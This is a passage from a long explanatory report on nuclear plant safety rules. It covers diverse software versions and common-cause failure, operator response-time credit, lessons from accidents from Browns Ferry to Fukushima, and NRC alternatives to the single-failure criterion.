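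This method does not require an estimate of how often the software fails. Dorman wrote that there was too little experience to support such estimates, so for the most important systems the staff could not accept a claim that good design had made a common-cause failure improbable enough. The 2024 guidance does allow an applicant to use a cautious failure probability below one, if the applicant can justify it and show that defense in depth remains adequate.

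The commissioners allowed more flexibility on manual controls than the staff wanted. An industry group had asked for risk information to count there too. The staff objected that operators without separate controls could not start critical functions if the computers failed. The commissioners kept the requirement for these controls but let applicants propose a different approach if the plant would be equally safe.

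In December 2025 the NRC proposed adding the 2018 edition of the standard IEEE 603 to its regulations, which cite the 1991 edition (NRC, 2025). In March 2026 it released drafts of the two-volume *Protecting Against Hazards from Common Causes in Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems* (NRC, 2026). Liu, Ma and Lane (2026), in *Reliability Study of Digital Instrumentation and Control Systems in Nuclear Power Plants*, report that the contribution of digital systems to risk remains difficult to quantify, partly because operating experience is limited and analysts classify failures inconsistently.

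### Do separate programmers make separate mistakes?

One possible remedy is N-version programming, first proposed in 1978, in which several teams write the same program separately and a vote among the versions' outputs decides the result. It relies on the hope that different programmers will make different mistakes.

Knight and Leveson, in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Graduate students and senior undergraduates at two universities wrote 27 versions from the same specification. The program read radar data and decided whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each version had to pass 200 acceptance tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on the same million inputs, chosen to resemble real use.

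Individually, the versions were reliable. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But at least two versions failed together on 1,255 of the million inputs, about ten times as many as would be expected if they failed independently. On two of the inputs, eight versions failed. Some programmers had made the same mistakes, such as comparing the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves. The two methods are equivalent in exact arithmetic but not after a computer has rounded the numbers.

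Knight and Leveson wrote that engineers must use several software versions with care and include dependent errors when calculating reliability, but they did not conclude that the technique is useless.

### Why difficult inputs cause joint failures

Versions can fail together even if the teams never communicate and make their mistakes separately. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee showed this mathematically in 1985. They defined the difficulty of an input as the probability that a newly written version would fail on it. If an input has difficulty θ, two separately written versions both fail on it with probability θ × θ. Averaging over all the inputs the system may receive gives:

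probability that both fail = (mean difficulty)² + variance of difficulty

The first term is the probability that both versions fail if their failures are independent. The variance measures how much the difficulty differs from one input to another. It can't be negative, so in this model two versions are never less likely to fail together than independent ones, and they are equally likely to only if every input is equally difficult.

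Suppose 10% of inputs are difficult, and each version fails on a difficult input with probability 0.1 and never fails on the rest. Each version then fails on 1% of inputs overall. Both versions fail on a given difficult input with probability 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.01, so their joint failure rate across all inputs is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.001. This is ten times the rate that independence would predict, which is 0.01 × 0.01, or 0.0001. The difference of 0.0009 is the variance in failure probability across inputs. In the beta-factor model described earlier, a joint rate of 0.001 would correspond to a shared fraction of about 9%.

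The next table keeps the average failure rate of one version at 1% and changes only how the difficulty is spread:

| Difficult inputs | Chance that a version fails on one | Chance that both versions fail |
|---|---|---|
| All of them | 1% | 0.0001 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.001 |
| 2% | 50% | 0.005 |
| 1% | 100% | 0.01 |

In the last row, every team's program fails on the same inputs, so a second version adds no protection. This could happen if the specification is wrong. For example, if it gives the wrong pressure for shutting down the reactor, even a careful team will program that pressure.

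Testing one version can't distinguish between these rows, because each version's failure rate is the same in all of them. An engineer would have to compare the failures of several versions, which is hard because good versions rarely fail.

### Is diversity still worth paying for?

Supporters of diversity can point to Knight and Leveson's own data. The experiment's failure counts give these averages over all possible pairs and trios of versions:

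| Arrangement | Failures per million inputs | If versions failed independently |
|---|---|---|
| One version | about 700 | about 700 |
| Two versions, both wrong | about 13 | about 0.4 |
| Three versions, at least two wrong | about 37 | about 1 |

A vote among three versions still failed only about a nineteenth as often as one version alone, though it would have done much better if the versions had failed independently. The comparison somewhat favors diversity, since one poor version caused about half of all the failures, and a careful buyer might have rejected it. Supporters of diversity also objected that students working on a course project are a poor guide to professional teams. That is a fair criticism of the exact numbers, but it doesn't affect the Eckhardt–Lee argument, because professionals also find some inputs harder than others.

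A stronger reply is that the two systems don't have to solve the same problem. In 1989, Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the model to cover teams that deliberately use different methods. Their version replaces the variance in the formula with a covariance, which measures whether the inputs that are difficult for one method are also difficult for the other. Unlike a variance, a covariance can be negative. If one method has trouble only with fast pressure drops and the other only with slow ones, the two never fail together, which is better than if their failures were independent.

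This makes functional and signal diversity more promising than a second program written to the same specification. A backup with both kinds of diversity might measure neutron levels instead of pressure and inject boron instead of inserting rods, so an error in the pressure calculation is unlikely to affect it. The NRC's policy allows the backup to perform a different function from the one that failed.

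But a second system has to be designed, tested and maintained. *Protecting Against Digital Common-Cause Failure* (2010), from the industry research group EPRI, argues that diversity adds complexity and gives little protection against errors in the requirements. It recommends combining diversity with defensive design measures. If either system can start emergency equipment, the plant also has two possible sources of false starts. The owner might do more good by spending the money on checking the requirements or simplifying the first program.

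Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026) reports that people have begun experimenting with many versions of the same program because language models have made them cheap to produce, although versions from one model may share its errors. In a nuclear plant, the cost of demonstrating that each version is safe would remain.

Engineers in other industries have not settled the question either. *Reducing the Risk of a Software Common Mode Failure* (Ashmore, Hadley and Sharp) surveyed research, standards and civil aircraft programs, and found that the danger was widely recognized but that there was no preferred way to protect against it. For nuclear plants, *Assessment of Technical Feasibility of Risk-Informed Approaches* (Azarm and Khericha, 2020), a contractors' report to the NRC, judged the agency's requirements on defense in depth and diversity to be the best available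 protection against common-cause failures in digital systems.

Nobody can reliably quantify that protection. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming independence when required reliability is extremely high. To show with 95% confidence that two versions fail together less than once in a million demands, testers would need about three million realistic trials without a joint failure. Anyone able to run that many trials could measure the pair's reliability directly and wouldn't need to assume independence. The NRC's policy is fairly well suited to this limitation because it calls for documented reasons why one fault is unlikely to defeat both systems and does not let the applicant multiply their failure rates as if they were independent.

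## How much may operator action count for?

Operators can back up automatic equipment and deal with problems its designers did not foresee. But regulators let the safety analysis count on very little operator action early in an accident. For later actions, the owner must still show that operators would notice the problem, know what to do and finish in time.

### Why automatic equipment goes first

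After a large pipe break, the emergency pumps must start within seconds, before anyone could diagnose the problem. Regulators also prefer automatic action when there is a little more time. *Early initiation of safety systems* (2024), a guide for inspectors at Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), says that operators are most likely to make mistakes just after an accident begins, when many alarms sound at once and nobody fully understands the situation. Operators can also override equipment that is working, as they did at Three Mile Island in 1979 when they cut back emergency cooling. British plants should therefore let operators start a safety system early, but not switch it off while the plant still needs it.

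In NRC's *Item B-17*, an assessment of whether plants should automate more actions, the staff assumed these failure rates:

| Who or what acts | Assumed failures |
|---|---|
| Trained operators, early in an accident | 1 in 100 |
| Trained operators, later and under less stress | 1 in 1,000 |
| Automatic safety controls | 1 in 10,000 |

These were rough judgments, and the staff called the uncertainties in the assessment very large.

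### What the owner has to show

The NRC's expectations appear mainly in NRC's *Information Notice No. 97-78* (1997) and NRC's *Human Factors Engineering* (2016), which is chapter 18 of the agency's review manual, NUREG-0800. They amount to roughly these conditions:

- Alarms or instruments that still work in the accident must tell operators that they need to act.
- A written procedure must direct them to the action.
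- The minimum crew must be able to do it, unless the owner shows that extra staff would arrive in time.
- Anyone who has to leave the control room must be able to reach the equipment despite heat, radiation, poor lighting or security doors.
- The operators must have trained for the action.
- They must have enough time, including time to recover from a plausible mistake.
- They must have demonstrated the action, normally in a simulator.

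The US industry standard on operator response times, ANSI/ANS-58.8, adds a human version of the single-failure criterion. It allows an owner to rely on operators only where one mistaken manipulation would not cause the plant to exceed its design limits.

### Where the time limits came from

In the 1970s, American designers often assumed that operators would do nothing useful for the first ten minutes. Bott and Haas, in *Safety Related Operator Action*, found no written basis for this "ten-minute rule". An American Nuclear Society committee began drafting a standard in 1973, using the same ten minutes as its starting point. The Atomic Energy Commission wanted more automation and suggested much longer times, such as an hour.

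The standard that emerged, ANSI/ANS-58.8, uses times based on simulator measurements. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2014), in *A Study of Time Response for Safety-Related Operator Actions in Non-LOCA Safety Analysis*, give its figures, in which *n* is the number of separate manipulations:

| How often the event is expected | Minutes to diagnose | Minutes to act | Total for one manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|
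| At least once in 10 years | 5 | 1 + *n* | 7 |
| Once in 10 to 100 years | 10 | 3 + *n* | 14 |
| Less often than once in 100 years | 20 | 5 + *n* | 26 |

The NRC has used the standard in reviews but never made it a general rule. In 1995 the staff proposed to close the question of automation by endorsing the 1994 edition. The agency's expert advisory committee objected that the standard's technical basis was not available for review, according to a later NRC letter. The staff closed the question in 2000 without new requirements, citing better training, simulators and emergency procedures. The current edition is the American Nuclear Society's *Time Response Criteria for Manual Actions at Nuclear Power Plants* (2024), which also covers how owners should validate and track response times.

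Several other countries use 30 minutes. In Britain, the analysis should not depend on operator action until about 30 minutes after the plant alerts the operators. WENRA, the association of Western European regulators, counts the 30 minutes from the start of the event and allows earlier action if the owner can justify it. An IAEA guide gives 30 minutes as an example for control room actions and 60 for actions elsewhere in the plant. South Korean analysts assume 30 minutes for accidents other than a loss of coolant.

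ONR acknowledges that its 30-minute figure is not based on a systematic study of how long operators need. The rule is meant to make designers provide automatic systems large enough to cope alone for a while.

Lee and colleagues consider it too pessimistic to assume that operators take 30 minutes to act in fairly common events. Their example is a break in the letdown line, a pipe that carries some of the reactor's cooling water away for cleaning. Korean plants assume 30 minutes, but the NRC accepted 10 minutes for the American design on which those plants are based. That is shorter than the 14 minutes the standard would give for an event in the class the American designers chose for this break.

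### A time budget for one action

Suppose a letdown line breaks outside the containment and radioactive water escapes. The operators must close two valves in series. Either valve can stop the leak, so the action would still succeed if they mishandled one. The analyst calculates that the release would reach its limit after 40 minutes.

| Step | Minutes |
|---|---|
| From the break to the limit | 40 |
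| Less the delay before the alarm | 1 |
| Less the time the valves take to close | 1 |
| **Time available to the operators** | **38** |
| Notice the alarm and open the procedure | 2 |
| Diagnose the leak | 7 |
| Operate the switches for both valves | 3 |
| **Time required** | **12** |
| **Margin** | **26** |

The NRC accepts a margin equal to the longest time operators would need to recover from any single credible error. If they might lose ten minutes by first following the procedure for a different leak, the 26-minute margin is sufficient. But NRC staff look more closely at actions with less than about 30 minutes of margin, and expect the owner to check the estimate by at least two methods.

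The fixed rules can give a different answer. For an event expected once in 10 to 100 years, ANSI/ANS-58.8 allows 15 minutes for two manipulations, so the leak stops 17 minutes after the break. Under the British rule, the operators cannot begin to act until minute 31, and the leak stops at minute 35. Both meet the 40-minute limit. If the limit were 25 minutes, the action would still pass under the American standard, and the time budget would leave 11 minutes of margin, but the action would fail under the British rule. The designer would then have to automate the valves or justify an exception.

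### Testing the claim in a simulator

A group that did not make the estimate should check it first, for example by walking through the procedure at a mock-up of the controls. The full test then uses a real-time simulator that copies the plant's control room. At an existing plant, every operating crew takes part. The owner tests actions taken outside the control room on the real equipment or an accurate copy.

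An action passes if the crews' average time does not exceed the estimated time required and each crew's time plus the margin is shorter than the time available. In the letdown example, suppose five crews take 9, 10, 11, 12 and 14 minutes. Their average is 11.2 minutes, below the estimate of 12. With the ten-minute margin for recovering from an error, the slowest crew needs 24 of the 38 minutes available, so the action passes. If it had failed, the owner would have had to change the design or the procedure and test again. The NRC advises considering automation if no manual approach succeeds.

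Success by all five crews is good evidence that the task can be done in the time available, but weak evidence of reliability. With one run per crew, the true failure rate could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence. Showing a failure rate below 1 in 100 at the same confidence would take about 300 runs without a failure.

### Replacing an automatic action with a manual one

In 1997 the NRC warned that more owners were counting on operators to do what automatic equipment was supposed to do, often without studying whether the operators could do it. The NRC's guidance at the time did not allow manual action to substitute for automatic protection of the plant's safety limits. Manual action might be acceptable for other functions, but generally only until the owner repaired the automatic equipment.

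At Prairie Island in Minnesota, a test showed that an emergency water intake could not supply enough cooling water after an earthquake if the river was low. The owner's new analysis assumed that operators would shut off less important equipment that used the water, and that a canal not designed for earthquakes would survive for at least an hour to give them time. The NRC objected to both assumptions, which it had not reviewed, and took enforcement action.

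At the Salem plant in New Jersey, operators had to take more than ten manual actions to switch from tank water to recirculated water after a pipe break. In 1996 the owner changed the procedure, which left them 11.3 minutes to make the switch after a small break. In the hardest case, a valve also failed to close automatically, but the crew tests left this out because the simulator could not reproduce it. The owner's analysis also ignored plausible operator errors. The NRC concluded that the owner had not adequately justified the change. A time budget should therefore include the worst single equipment failure, since that failure may add to the operators' work.

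NRC staff now use *Guidance for the Review of Changes to Human Actions* (NUREG-1764) to decide how closely to examine a change. They calculate how much the plant's risk would rise if operators always failed at the action, and how much of the present risk comes from operators' failures at it. Suppose a plant's core damage frequency is one in 100,000 years, and would be one in 10,000 if operators always failed at a certain task. If they actually fail once in a hundred times, those failures account for about 9% of the present risk, but losing the action would raise the risk tenfold. The NRC reviews high-risk actions in the most detail. It generally doesn't want them in a plant but accepts that some exist, including the switch to recirculation.

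### How long crews take and how often they err

The best detailed figures here are old. Beare, Crowe and colleagues (1982), in *Criteria for Safety-Related Nuclear Power Plant Operator Actions*, recorded 24 teams handling ten simulated faults at a boiling-water reactor. They measured the time until a team's first significant action, with these results for four of the faults:

| Fault | Average (geometric mean) | Fastest team | Slowest team |
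|---|---|---|---|
| A feedwater pump's turbine stops | 10 seconds | 2 seconds | 78 seconds |
| The plant loses grid power | 12 seconds | 2 seconds | 32 seconds |
| A relief valve opens by mistake | 89 seconds | 14 seconds | 262 seconds |
| The condenser gradually loses its vacuum | 185 seconds | 86 seconds | 385 seconds |

Even the slowest response was well under ten minutes, which seems to support critics of the 30-minute rule. But these are times to the first action, not to the end of the task, and operators often reacted to symptoms before they had worked out the cause. The teams also knew that something would go wrong, and had four or five members when two or three was more usual. In one exercise, a faulty controller sent too much water to the reactor, and eight teams did not correct it in time to prevent an automatic shutdown.

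The teams left out more than 5% of the actions expected of them, although the data on these errors were limited. Some omissions may have been harmless, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the 1-in-100 failure rate that NRC staff assumed, but it suggests that quick reactions are not enough to justify credit for operator action. Response times had no clear relation to the severity of the event, although the draft standard allowed more time for severe ones.

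### Reactors that need no operator action

The first half hour matters much less in passive plants, which provide 72 hours of cooling without operators. Part 53, the new US licensing route, goes further with a class of "self-reliant-mitigation" facilities. Under eCFR's *Facility licensees for self-reliant-mitigation facilities*, such a plant must meet its safety criteria without counting any human action, and its defense in depth may not depend on important human actions. Credible human errors must not be able to disable its safety features. The criteria for this class contain no 72-hour cutoff, so a plant that relied on people to refill tanks on the fourth day would probably not qualify.

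eCFR's *Defining, fulfilling, and maintaining the role of personnel in ensuring safe operations* still requires these plants to have enough licensed operators to monitor fueled reactors continually, and those operators must be able to shut down a reactor immediately from wherever they are working. All other Part 53 plants must show through human factors analysis that their proposed number of operators is enough to maintain the safety functions.

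Every Part 53 plant must also have engineering expertise available to the shift, in case operators meet a situation that their procedures and training don't cover.

### Does the rule undervalue people?

Bott and Haas pointed out that the qualities that make operators useful in extreme events, such as adaptability and the ability to correct their own errors, also make their performance hard to predict. A safety analysis that leaves out early human action may therefore describe a worse accident than would happen. It also gives the owner little reward for making improvised repairs easier.

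The objection is weaker than it looks, because the rule limits only what the analysis may assume. British operators may still restore a failed safety system at any time, including in the first 30 minutes. Probabilistic risk assessments can also include early human action, using realistic times. Operators who act faster than the analysis assumed give the plant extra margin, but a plant that depends on a fast response may have no protection if they misread the situation. The case for giving operators more credit is stronger later in an accident, when they have had time to understand what is wrong and can try a second approach if the first fails.

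## What have accidents shown about the criterion?

In five events between 1975 and 2011, nuclear plants had spare equipment of the kind the single-failure criterion requires, but it gave less protection than its designers expected. US regulators responded partly by requiring plants to survive specified combinations of failures.

### Browns Ferry, 1975

On March 22, 1975, Units 1 and 2 of the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama were at full power while workers sealed a hole where cables passed through a wall. They used a candle to check for drafts, and at about 12:20 p.m. the flame lit their temporary foam seal. According to the NRC's *Bulletin 75-04A* (1975), the draft pulled the fire through to the far side of the wall, and the workers apparently didn't realize it was spreading there. Nuclear Engineering International reports that firefighters arrived at 1:45 p.m., but plant staff would not let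 them use water until about 7:00. The fire was out 45 minutes later.

The fire damaged about 1,600 cables, 628 of them safety-related, and affected both trains. Unit 1 lost all its emergency core cooling systems (Lochbaum 2016, *Nuclear Plant Accidents*). An NRC study of cable failures traces part of the loss to control-room lights that showed the status of the plant's electric power. The designers thought that resistors isolated these lights from the safety circuits, so they did not separate the two trains' light cables. When the insulation burned away, current flowed backward from the lights to the power panels and kept breakers open, which cut off redundant equipment.

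Regulators had accepted the plant's two trains as meeting the criterion. A strict analysis might have found that they did not, because the light circuits linked the trains and the criterion counts all failures resulting from one occurrence as a single failure. But *Recommendations Related to Browns Ferry Fire* (Collins, Levine and colleagues, 1976) cautions that the license reviews of 1966 to 1972 reflected the knowledge of the time, and that much of what seemed evident after the fire had not been evident before.

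Operators saved the core with ordinary equipment. Shortly after 1:00 p.m. a steam valve closed, cutting the reactor off from its main condenser and its steam-driven feedwater pumps. Normal shutdown cooling did not return until 4:30 the next morning, according to the NRC. Until then, operators released steam through relief valves to lower the pressure and pumped in water with a condensate booster pump, which normally helps supply the feedwater system. The water level fell from about 16 feet above the fuel to about 4 feet. This method was fragile because the fire disabled 7 of the 11 relief valves and cut off the air supply to the other four.

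The fire led to the separation rules in Appendix R, adopted in 1980. The rules also cover circuits like those of the indicator lights. Owners must now either separate these circuits as they would safety circuits or isolate them from the safety circuits. In a fact sheet archived in 2009, the NRC stated that no later fire at a US plant had affected the safe operation of a reactor. That record is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for any particular rule because such fires were already rare.

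### Three Mile Island, 1979

On March 28, 1979, Unit 2 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania lost its normal feedwater. Pressure rose, and a relief valve opened. The valve should have closed again 13 seconds into the accident, but it stayed open for 2 hours and 22 minutes, according to *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island*, an account by the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert. A control room light showed that the electric power holding the valve open had gone off, so the operators assumed the valve had shut.

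The backup feedwater pumps all started, but staff had left a valve closed on each of their two supply lines, and no water reached the steam generators for eight minutes. The emergency injection pumps also started, about two minutes into the accident. A gauge suggested that the cooling circuit had too much water, so the operators turned off one pump and cut back the flow. More than a third of the coolant escaped in the first 100 minutes, and about half the core melted. The containment held most of the radioactive material, and the public received only small doses.

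At Three Mile Island, the injection system met the criterion and would have kept the core covered if the operators had left it running. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) still blamed the licensing method, which required applicants to analyze only accidents with a single failure. This accident involved several. The Commission also found that neither the relief valve nor the second valve behind it was classed as safety-related, so the stricter rules applied to neither. The relief valve was left out because the second valve could block the flow, and the second valve was left out because it had the relief valve in front of it.

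The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Final Report* (1979) found a related weakness at other plants, where some backup feedwater systems were rather unreliable. The criterion had not revealed this because it left out some passive failures and operator errors. But the task force thought the main deficiency was the lack of attention to people, including their training, procedures and instruments.

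An incident at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio had been a warning. In September 1977, operators there also interrupted emergency injection. The NRC published an account headed "valve malfunction" that didn't mention what the operators had done. One of the agency's inspectors spent about five months trying to get the problem taken seriously, and finally met two of the commissioners a week before the Three Mile Island accident.

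The reforms that followed dealt mostly with operators, control rooms and emergency procedures, and left the criterion unchanged. The task force argued that, once these reforms were in place, stricter rules for design-basis accidents would bring diminishing returns. It recommended preparing for melted cores, for example with filtered vents.

### Salem, 1983

At Salem Unit 1 in New Jersey, two breakers in series supplied the power that held up the control rods. Opening either one would drop the rods and stop the chain reaction, so the design could tolerate the failure of one breaker. On February 22 and 25, 1983, neither breaker opened when the protection system sent its signal. Operators shut down the reactor by hand both times.

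The NRC's *Issue 75* attributes the failures to improper maintenance, which had left the same part badly worn in both breakers. The automatic signal worked by cutting power to this part, which then released the breaker. The manual switch also activated a second device, a shunt trip, which opened the breaker in a different way. The plant therefore had some diversity, but only if a person acted. On February 22, the operators used the switch at almost the same moment as the automatic signal, so nobody noticed that the signal had failed to open the breakers. The plant restarted and ran until the second failure.

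The NRC had already warned plant owners about closely related breaker problems in two bulletins and a circular. In July 1983 it ordered several changes:

- Owners had to analyze every unplanned shutdown before restarting.
- They had to test safety equipment after maintenance.
- At Westinghouse and Babcock & Wilcox plants, the automatic signal had to operate the shunt trip too.
- Tests had to check the two ways of opening a breaker separately.

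### Forsmark, 2006

On July 25, 2006, a maintenance error caused a short circuit in the switchyard of the Forsmark plant in Sweden. When Unit 1 disconnected from the grid, its generator voltage jumped to 118% of normal. The surge spread into the plant and disabled two of the four battery-backed supplies that power essential instruments and controls.

All four emergency diesel generators started, but each generator's speed control relied on the battery-backed supply of its own train, so two of the generators could not deliver power. *Safety and Radiation Protection at Swedish Nuclear Power Plants 2006* (2007), a report by Sweden's nuclear regulators, SKI and SSI, says that operators reconnected the two unpowered trains to the grid after 22 minutes, working without some of their instruments. After about 45 minutes they confirmed that the reactor was stable.

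This design met the single-failure criterion. Each generator depended only on its own train's batteries, so losing one battery-backed supply would have disabled only one train. The criterion did not cover a surge that reached all four supplies at once, and the plant's safety analysis had not included one.

Each train could supply half of what a design-basis accident requires, so the two that still worked were just enough. If one of those two had been out for repair, the plant would have had only half of what it needed for such an accident. No pipe broke, and the core had enough cooling throughout. Duchac and Noël (2011), in *Disturbances in the European Nuclear Power Plant Safety Related Electrical Systems*, write that nobody knows why the shared flaw did not affect the other two generators. Having four trains did provide a real margin, but it may have been partly luck that two kept working.

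The reactor stayed shut until September 29. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Regulators get tough on Forsmark*, the regulator required a battery-backed supply that could better withstand voltage surges, secure power from the diesel generators, and control room displays that would keep working. Another plant of very similar design had already removed the dependency, but Duchac and Noël think Forsmark's staff probably didn't know about the change.

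### Fukushima Daiichi, 2011

On March 11, 2011, an earthquake cut off grid power to Japan's Fukushima Daiichi plant, and the emergency generators started. Less than an hour later, a tsunami more than twice the height assumed in the design flooded the site. Only one of the plant's 13 emergency diesel generators, at Unit 6, could still supply power. Air-cooled generators at Units 2 and 4 survived the flooding, but their electrical panels were in a flooded basement. Three of the six reactors had been operating, and all three suffered core damage.

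Each reactor had redundant generators, and the criterion required nothing more for a flood above the design height. As at Forsmark, one outside event affected equipment that analysts had treated as separate.

The flood also disabled equipment meant for later stages of the accident. Unit 1 had an isolation condenser, which can cool the reactor without pumps. Lankin, Lyubarskiy and colleagues conclude in *Risk-Informed Application of Fail-Safe Design Principle* (2015) that valves inside the containment probably closed automatically when the batteries failed. The designers had chosen "closed" as the safe position, probably to prevent the system from starting by mistake. At 6:18 p.m. operators opened two other valves, but they saw no sign that the condenser was working.

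The containment vent needed electricity and compressed air to open. Operators opened it at 2:00 p.m. the next day, about 14 hours after deciding to vent. By then hydrogen had probably leaked into the reactor building, where it later exploded. The electronic lock on a security gate also stayed shut without power, which delayed a fire engine for hours.

The third and fourth levels of defense therefore failed together at Units 1 to 3, and the public had to rely on the fifth, evacuation. Units 5 and 6 avoided core damage because operators ran a cable to Unit 5 from Unit 6's generator, the only one left. Connections between units can also let failures spread.

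### Rules that assume several failures

Three US rules now require plants to cope with failures that go beyond the single-failure criterion:

| Rule | Adopted | Assumed failures | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 CFR 50.62 | 1984 | A fairly common disturbance occurs and the reactor doesn't shut down automatically | Separate equipment to limit the damage or shut down the reactor |
| 10 CFR 50.63 | 1988 | The grid and all emergency AC generators fail | Keep the core cooled and the containment intact for a set time, often four or eight hours |
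| 10 CFR 50.155 | 2019 | A natural disaster cuts off all AC power and the normal route for removing heat, possibly at every reactor on the site | Maintain or restore cooling and containment, using portable equipment and outside help |

The first rule came the year after Salem, but it had been under discussion for years. In 1979 the President's Commission cited failure to shut down as an example of a problem the NRC had left unresolved. The rule requires pressurized-water reactors to have equipment diverse from the normal protection system to start backup feedwater and stop the turbine. Boiling-water reactors need a second way to trigger the control rods, a system that injects boron, and automatic shutdown of the pumps that circulate water through the core. Pressurized-water reactors from two of the three US makers must also have a diverse shutdown system, but those from Westinghouse, which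 built Salem, are not required to have one.

The station blackout rule came mainly from risk studies and records of power failures, not from one accident. How long a plant must be able to withstand a blackout depends on the number and reliability of its generators, how often it is likely to lose the grid, and how soon the grid is likely to return. Under the rule's definition of a blackout, no further single failure occurs and battery-powered equipment keeps working. The blackout at Fukushima exceeded both the required duration and the assumed damage. Plans called for the plant to run on batteries for up to eight hours, but power took nine days to return, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Fire When Not Ready*.

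The third rule grew out of an order the NRC issued on March 12, 2012, a year after Fukushima. Plants first use installed equipment, then portable pumps and generators kept on site, then equipment brought from elsewhere. Industry guidance applies the single-failure idea to the portable equipment by calling for one more set than the number of reactors. The guidance generally assumes that the installed batteries survive, which they didn't at Fukushima Units 1 and 2.

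The rule also has a gap, because it requires reasonable protection for the portable equipment only against natural events as severe as those in the plant's design basis. At Fukushima, the design-basis flood estimate was too low. The NRC's staff wanted the rule to include newer and sometimes higher estimates of floods and earthquakes, but a majority of the commissioners removed that requirement and left the matter to plant-by-plant reviews.

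### Two events in which the spares were enough

Successes attract much less attention. On November 14, 2006, less than four months after the Forsmark event, a transformer exploded and burned at Ringhals 3, also in Sweden. Two electrical panels lost power, and their diesel generators started automatically. The reactor shut down and all the safety systems worked. SKI and SSI cover this in one paragraph of a report mainly about Forsmark.

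No safety equipment failed at Ringhals, so the event did not test the spares. A better test came on August 23, 2011, when an earthquake cut the two reactors at North Anna in Virginia off from the grid. All four emergency generators started, but one stopped within an hour because of a coolant leak. The other three kept running, and operators replaced the fourth with a generator installed for station blackouts. Both reactors stayed safe after losing the grid and one generator, which is almost exactly what the criterion requires analysts to assume.

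### What a handful of events can prove

One accident can disprove a claim that two trains are independent without showing how often such claims are wrong. These five events are also a biased sample, because people remember and investigate the cases in which protection failed.

The criterion makes the bias worse. Suppose that in 1,000 emergencies, one of the two trains fails on its own ten times, and a shared cause stops both trains once. If the criterion works perfectly against single failures, only the shared failure leads to an accident. The accident record then shows only multiple failures, even though the spare train was enough in ten of the eleven cases where something failed.

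Larger collections of events help, but they also have gaps. Duchac and Noël found about 120 electrical disturbances in an international database covering 1985 to 2008, and 47% involved a loss of power to safety equipment. But countries report to the database voluntarily, and many minor events go undetected or unreported. Duchac and Noël therefore declined to draw general conclusions from the figures.

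It is also hard to know what a different rule would have achieved. One way to approach this is to ask whether another identical train would have helped:

| Event | Would one more identical train have helped? |
|---|---|
| Browns Ferry | Only if its cables avoided the fire |
| Three Mile Island | Probably not, since the operators thought there was too much water |
| Salem | Probably not, if a third breaker had received the same maintenance |
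| Forsmark | Possibly, since two of the four trains survived |
| Fukushima Daiichi | Only if it stood above the flood or was protected from it |

These answers are judgments, but they suggest that a stricter version of the test would have made little difference in most of the five cases.

Some people conclude that the criterion failed because it focused analysts on isolated breakdowns, while the serious events came from fire, poor maintenance, a voltage surge, a flood and operators who were misled. The President's Commission also said that relying on the "safety-related" label had led the industry to equate following the rules with operating safely.

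Others can reply that the criterion served its limited purpose. It was never meant to protect against failures with a shared cause, and regulators acknowledged in 1971 that they had not settled how to treat them. The emergency pumps at Three Mile Island worked until operators reduced their flow, and the spare trains at Forsmark were sufficient. At Browns Ferry, the fault lay partly in an analysis that missed a connection between the trains.

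The second reading fits the wording of the rule better, and North Anna supports it. But the first reading is a fair criticism of how the industry and its regulators used the result. Until the 1980s, a US plant could satisfy the criterion and get a license without showing that it could survive a total loss of AC power or a failure to shut down, although engineers already knew both were possible.

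## Should the single-failure criterion be kept?

The NRC responded to past accidents by adding other rules and leaving the single-failure criterion unchanged. Since 2003, though, its staff have studied ways to loosen or replace the criterion, and developers of some new reactors can now apply for a license without using it.

### Unlikely combinations and likelier ones

Critics say the criterion makes owners protect against some extremely unlikely combinations of failures while it ignores likelier ones. Suppose, using made-up but plausible numbers, that the largest coolant pipe breaks once in 100,000 years. The grid fails at the same time in one of every 100 such breaks, and one of the plant's two diesel generators doesn't start in one of every 50. All three happen together about once in 500 million years, and the analyst must show that the plant survives.

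If the same plant loses the grid once every 25 years, and both generators fail together six times in 10,000 demands, as in the earlier example with 5% shared failures, it loses all AC power about once in 42,000 years. That is 12,000 times as often as the first combination, yet the criterion doesn't cover it. The station blackout rule later covered this case.

The NRC's Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS) accepted much of this criticism in its *Draft Commission Paper on Risk-Informed Alternatives to the Single Failure Criterion* (2005). The committee cited an NRC staff study that used risk models to test how much spare equipment matters. The effect of removing redundancy on the estimated frequency of core damage varied by a factor of about 100 between systems, from hardly any increase to a large one, although the criterion treats these systems alike.

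### Why defenders want a fixed rule

The same letter credited the criterion with generally producing robust designs, because looking for the worst single failure makes engineers study a plant's weaknesses systematically. Defenders add that a risk model contains only the failures analysts thought of. A spare train also protects against causes nobody listed, provided they stop only one train. This somewhat weakens the staff's finding, since a model that omits a type of failure understates the value of the spare that would cover it.

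A fixed rule is also easier to enforce. An inspector can use drawings to check whether a second pump has its own power supply, but can't easily check whether a pump meets a reliability target. Suppose the target is one failure in 1,000 starts and the plant tests the pump every month, or 120 times in ten years. A pump that just meets the target has an 11% chance of failing at least one test, while a pump that fails ten times as often has a 30% chance of passing them all. Regulators therefore couldn't be sure from the test record which owners had missed the target.

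### The alternatives of 2005

In March 2003 the commissioners told the staff to look into alternatives for emergency core cooling. The staff widened the study to every safety function and reported in August 2005 in a paper known as SECY-05-0138, NRC's *Risk-Informed and Performance-Based Alternatives to the Single-Failure Criterion* (2005). It compared the existing practice with three alternatives:

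| Option | What would change | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the criterion | Nothing, except that the NRC would go on settling problems case by case | Requirements may remain inconsistent |
| Choose failures by frequency | Analysts could drop very rare sequences from the design-basis analysis, and might have to add likelier ones | Many rare sequences can add up to a sizable risk |
| Match redundancy to importance | Owners could have fewer spares in safety-related systems that matter little to risk | The accident analysis might have to change too |
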